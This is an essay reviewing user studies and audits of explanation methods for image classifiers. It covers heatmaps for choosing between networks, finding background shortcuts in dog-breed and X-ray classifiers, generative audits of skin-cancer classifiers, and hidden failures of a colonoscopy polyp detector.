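In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience for two tasks and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Both tasks used networks meant to detect buses and trains in photographs.

In the first task, participants compared two networks. One was trained on correctly labelled photographs. The other had a planted fault, because every photograph labelled "bus or train" in its training set actually showed a car, van or truck. Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' outputs, then said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new ones. They also answered three questions about which network a company should install at a station, depending on whether the company most wanted to avoid false alarms or misses.

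The second task was a counterfactual simulation with the sound network. Participants saw a photograph, the network's output and a copy of the photograph with a blurred rectangle over 36% of it. They had to say whether the blur would change the output. They learned from 32 worked examples and judged 12 pairs.

One group saw no heatmaps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial "oracle" heatmaps, either during training only or during both training and the test. The researchers used simple rules to draw oracle heatmaps that would point strongly to the right answer.

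| Heatmaps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps. The result closest to significance was that people who had SmoothGrad throughout chose the right network 19 points less often than that group (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

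This is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help, because each group had only about six people. I calculate roughly that a gain had to reach nearly 20 points to be statistically significant. Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on the huskies would have met that threshold, but almost no other heatmap result so far would have. The published margins of error also seem to treat all the answers in a group as independent, which understates the uncertainty if some people are better at the task than others.

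The oracle result is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that even a heatmap that gives away the answer doesn't help people who can't interpret it. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle heatmaps always showed which network to choose, so anyone who knew how to read this difference would have scored 100% on the 12 photographs. People who could see these heatmaps during the test averaged 75.6%, and they interpreted them in widely different ways.

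Only the oracle helped people describe the networks, and only in the first task, though Im and colleagues report that explanations helped. In that task, 5 of 12 people with the oracle mentioned that the faulty network reacted to cars, compared with 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 1 of 6 without heatmaps.

In the blur task, heatmaps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. If the network had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring part of it didn't change the output. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Yet the people who described the pattern made little use of it. If about half the test photographs had a negative output, applying the pattern to those and guessing on the rest would give about 75%, but this group scored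 56.9%. Perhaps they put the pattern into words only when the researchers asked them at the end.

### Recommending a network with a planted fault

Engineers often have to decide whether a network is fit for use at all. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether it was ready for customers. Besides a sound network, they judged four faulty cases:

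- a network whose training photographs showed each breed against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees
- a network trained on random labels
- a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights
- the sound network applied to breeds it had never learned

In the last three cases the networks' labels were plainly wrong. People rejected these networks and mostly gave the labels as their reason, so the heatmaps could add little. Some faults may not show up in heatmaps at all. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds and dogs with a tenth of the training labels swapped. Its heatmaps of the mislabelled pictures looked much the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels.

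The backgrounds were a better test of heatmaps. The test and training photographs had the same backgrounds, so the labels presumably looked right. The table gives average ratings.

| | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Network that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With Saliency and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty network at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the two about equally, although most said the heatmap didn't mark what they expected. Some people in each heatmap group recommended the faulty network.

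Every tester had heatmaps, so we can't tell how they would have rated the networks without them. A row of images showing every beagle in a canyon might have been enough to make a tester suspicious.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A feature such as these backgrounds is a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with a label in the training pictures but has no real connection to what the label means. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and also asked whether testers can find a shortcut that nobody has warned them about.

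The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, again rated networks that sorted dogs by breed. The researchers told one group, but not the other, that the network might rely on a shortcut. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and some saw the training images that had most influenced the output. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with pictures. The table shows median ratings.

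| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the network with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the shortcut is unknown, but the median ratings are slightly more favourable. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and SmoothGrad and TCAV did so without lowering the rating of the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a tester who gives it might investigate further or might let the network through.

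Tests without participants help to explain why unknown shortcuts are so hard to find. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the X-rays of one age group. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they measured

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x_{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x$ is an image without the shortcut, $x_{+}$ is the same image with the shortcut added, and $j$ is the label that went with the shortcut in training. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut switched its output to $j$ more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

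When the tag was in the picture, the faulty network's heatmaps marked it fairly well. Their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. The heatmaps also produced false alarms, because those from a network without the fault, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the tag map.

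A heatmap could not mark the tag when the tag was not in the picture. The engineer therefore has to look at an image that contains the shortcut, and at the heatmap for the label associated with the shortcut. If 1% of X-rays carry the tag, someone who checks 50 at random has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one that does. Laypeople did learn that the husky network relied on the background, but every photograph they saw had snow or grass in it. ACE finds concepts by itself, but its first step, cutting pictures into segments, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

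An engineer who already suspects that the classifier relies on the tag has little need for an explanation, because pasting the tag onto some X-rays and watching the output, as in the score above, is a more direct test. Explanations would be most useful to an engineer who doesn't yet suspect a fault, but in these experiments they did a poor job of raising suspicion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that conclusion. It proposes a common measure of how well different explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. The 2022 figures from Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four methods, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison,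 and an odd-looking heatmap doesn't identify the tag as the cause.

### Altering the images and asking doctors what changed

An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect can have a program alter images until the classifier's output changes, then look at what the program altered. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers this way, including two smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). They later published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

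For each classifier, they trained an image generator to redraw a photograph of a skin lesion so that the classifier would give it a requested score. Training minimised a sum of three penalties:

$$L_G = \lambda_1 L_{\text{realism}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{similarity}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{score}}.$$

The first penalty is small when a second network can't distinguish the redrawn picture from a real photograph. The second is small when the generator can turn the redrawn picture back into the original, which discourages needless changes. The third is small when the classifier gives the score the researchers asked for. Earlier work had recommended a weight of 100 for the second penalty, but the team lowered it to 3 so that people could see the changes.

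They also altered the training so that the generator would change only what affected the classifier's output. This guards against misleading side effects, like the faint background changes in Sixt and colleagues' pictures of block animals.

Each pair of pictures came from one photograph, and the classifier labelled one picture benign and the other malignant. The pairs contained thousands of pictures in total. Two dermatologists reviewed them separately, without knowing the classifier's labels. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma and then described the differences in their own words.

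The difference they named most often was a darker lesion, which appeared in most pairs for every classifier. They also named more colours and irregular pigment networks. Dermatologists use all of these signs. But some differences lay outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, and the texture and pinkness of the skin. Pinker skin shifted the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and that of the app Scanoma towards "malignant".

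DeGrave and colleagues checked the result for pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions that the pairs had suggested. The researchers couldn't check most of the other features this way, because no available tool could add something like an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

Su-In Lee, one of the audit's leaders, argues in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps are unsuited to such features because the features overlap and consist of textures and tones. That is plausible, as with the block animals, but the audit didn't give anyone heatmaps for comparison.

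It also did not test whether the dermatologists could predict a classifier's output on a new photograph. They learned whether a feature raises or lowers the output, but not whether the change is large enough to alter a diagnosis. The colour shift's largest average effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop of that size would change the diagnosis only for lesions that had scored between 0.5 and 0.67.

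The number of times the dermatologists named a feature doesn't measure its strength either, because a change that is hard to see can have a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss patterns peculiar to a network, and that the audit reveals little about features that rarely appear in the photographs. Darker skin around the lesion was associated with "malignant" predictions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone, lighting or both.

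### Rare failures behind a good average

A doctor who uses a classifier needs to know how far to rely on a particular output. An auditor decides whether the classifier should be used at all, and so has to anticipate failures that may occur once in a thousand images. Someone can predict the classifier's behaviour very well on average and still fail to anticipate these rare failures.

A balanced test set doesn't solve the problem, because every error counts equally and most of the errors are common ones. Suppose a test has 50 correct outputs and 50 errors, of which 45 are a harmless confusion between two kinds of mole and 5 are missed cancers. A person who predicts everything except the missed cancers still scores 95%.

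In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) came across a real hidden fault while developing an audit protocol for colonoscopy classifiers. They trained a network to recognise polyps (growths in the bowel), and it classified 97.3% of 932 test images correctly. But doctors had already lifted 149 of the 155 test polyps with coloured fluid for removal. The network found 98% of these but only two of the six ordinary polyps.

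The network made 25 errors: 18 false alarms on dyed tissue where a doctor had removed a polyp, three missed dyed polyps and four missed ordinary polyps. Someone who foresaw every error except the four missed ordinary polyps would predict 99.6% of the outputs correctly without knowing that the network tends to miss such polyps. Six images are too few to give a reliable rate, but a separate set of 1,000 images of ordinary polyps showed a similar pattern. Only 239 of them scored at least 0.80, while the dyed polyps in the test averaged 0.95.

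The researchers discovered this weakness by sorting the test results by type of image. On the 172 ordinary polyps that scored at least 0.90, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay outside the polyp 51% of the time, slightly worse than the 47% for a map that always marked the centre of the picture. For HiResCAM, a related method, the figure was 6%. An auditor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might conclude that the network was not using the polyps, while one who saw only the HiResCAM heatmaps might conclude that it was relying on the right part of the image, although the network's outputs were identical.

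The results also depended on the network. Across nine networks (three designs, each trained three times), Grad-CAM's figure on the same 172 images ranged from 11% to 93%. A deletion test couldn't show which heatmaps to trust, because blanking out random pixels lowered the network's score more than blanking out the pixels any of the methods had marked.

Under the protocol, an auditor checks the network's scores, compares several heatmap methods on the same images, repeats the comparison on other networks and tries the chosen method on images from other collections. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco leave testing readers to a later study, so nobody has yet checked whether a doctor or engineer who studies these heatmaps can predict which polyps the network will miss.
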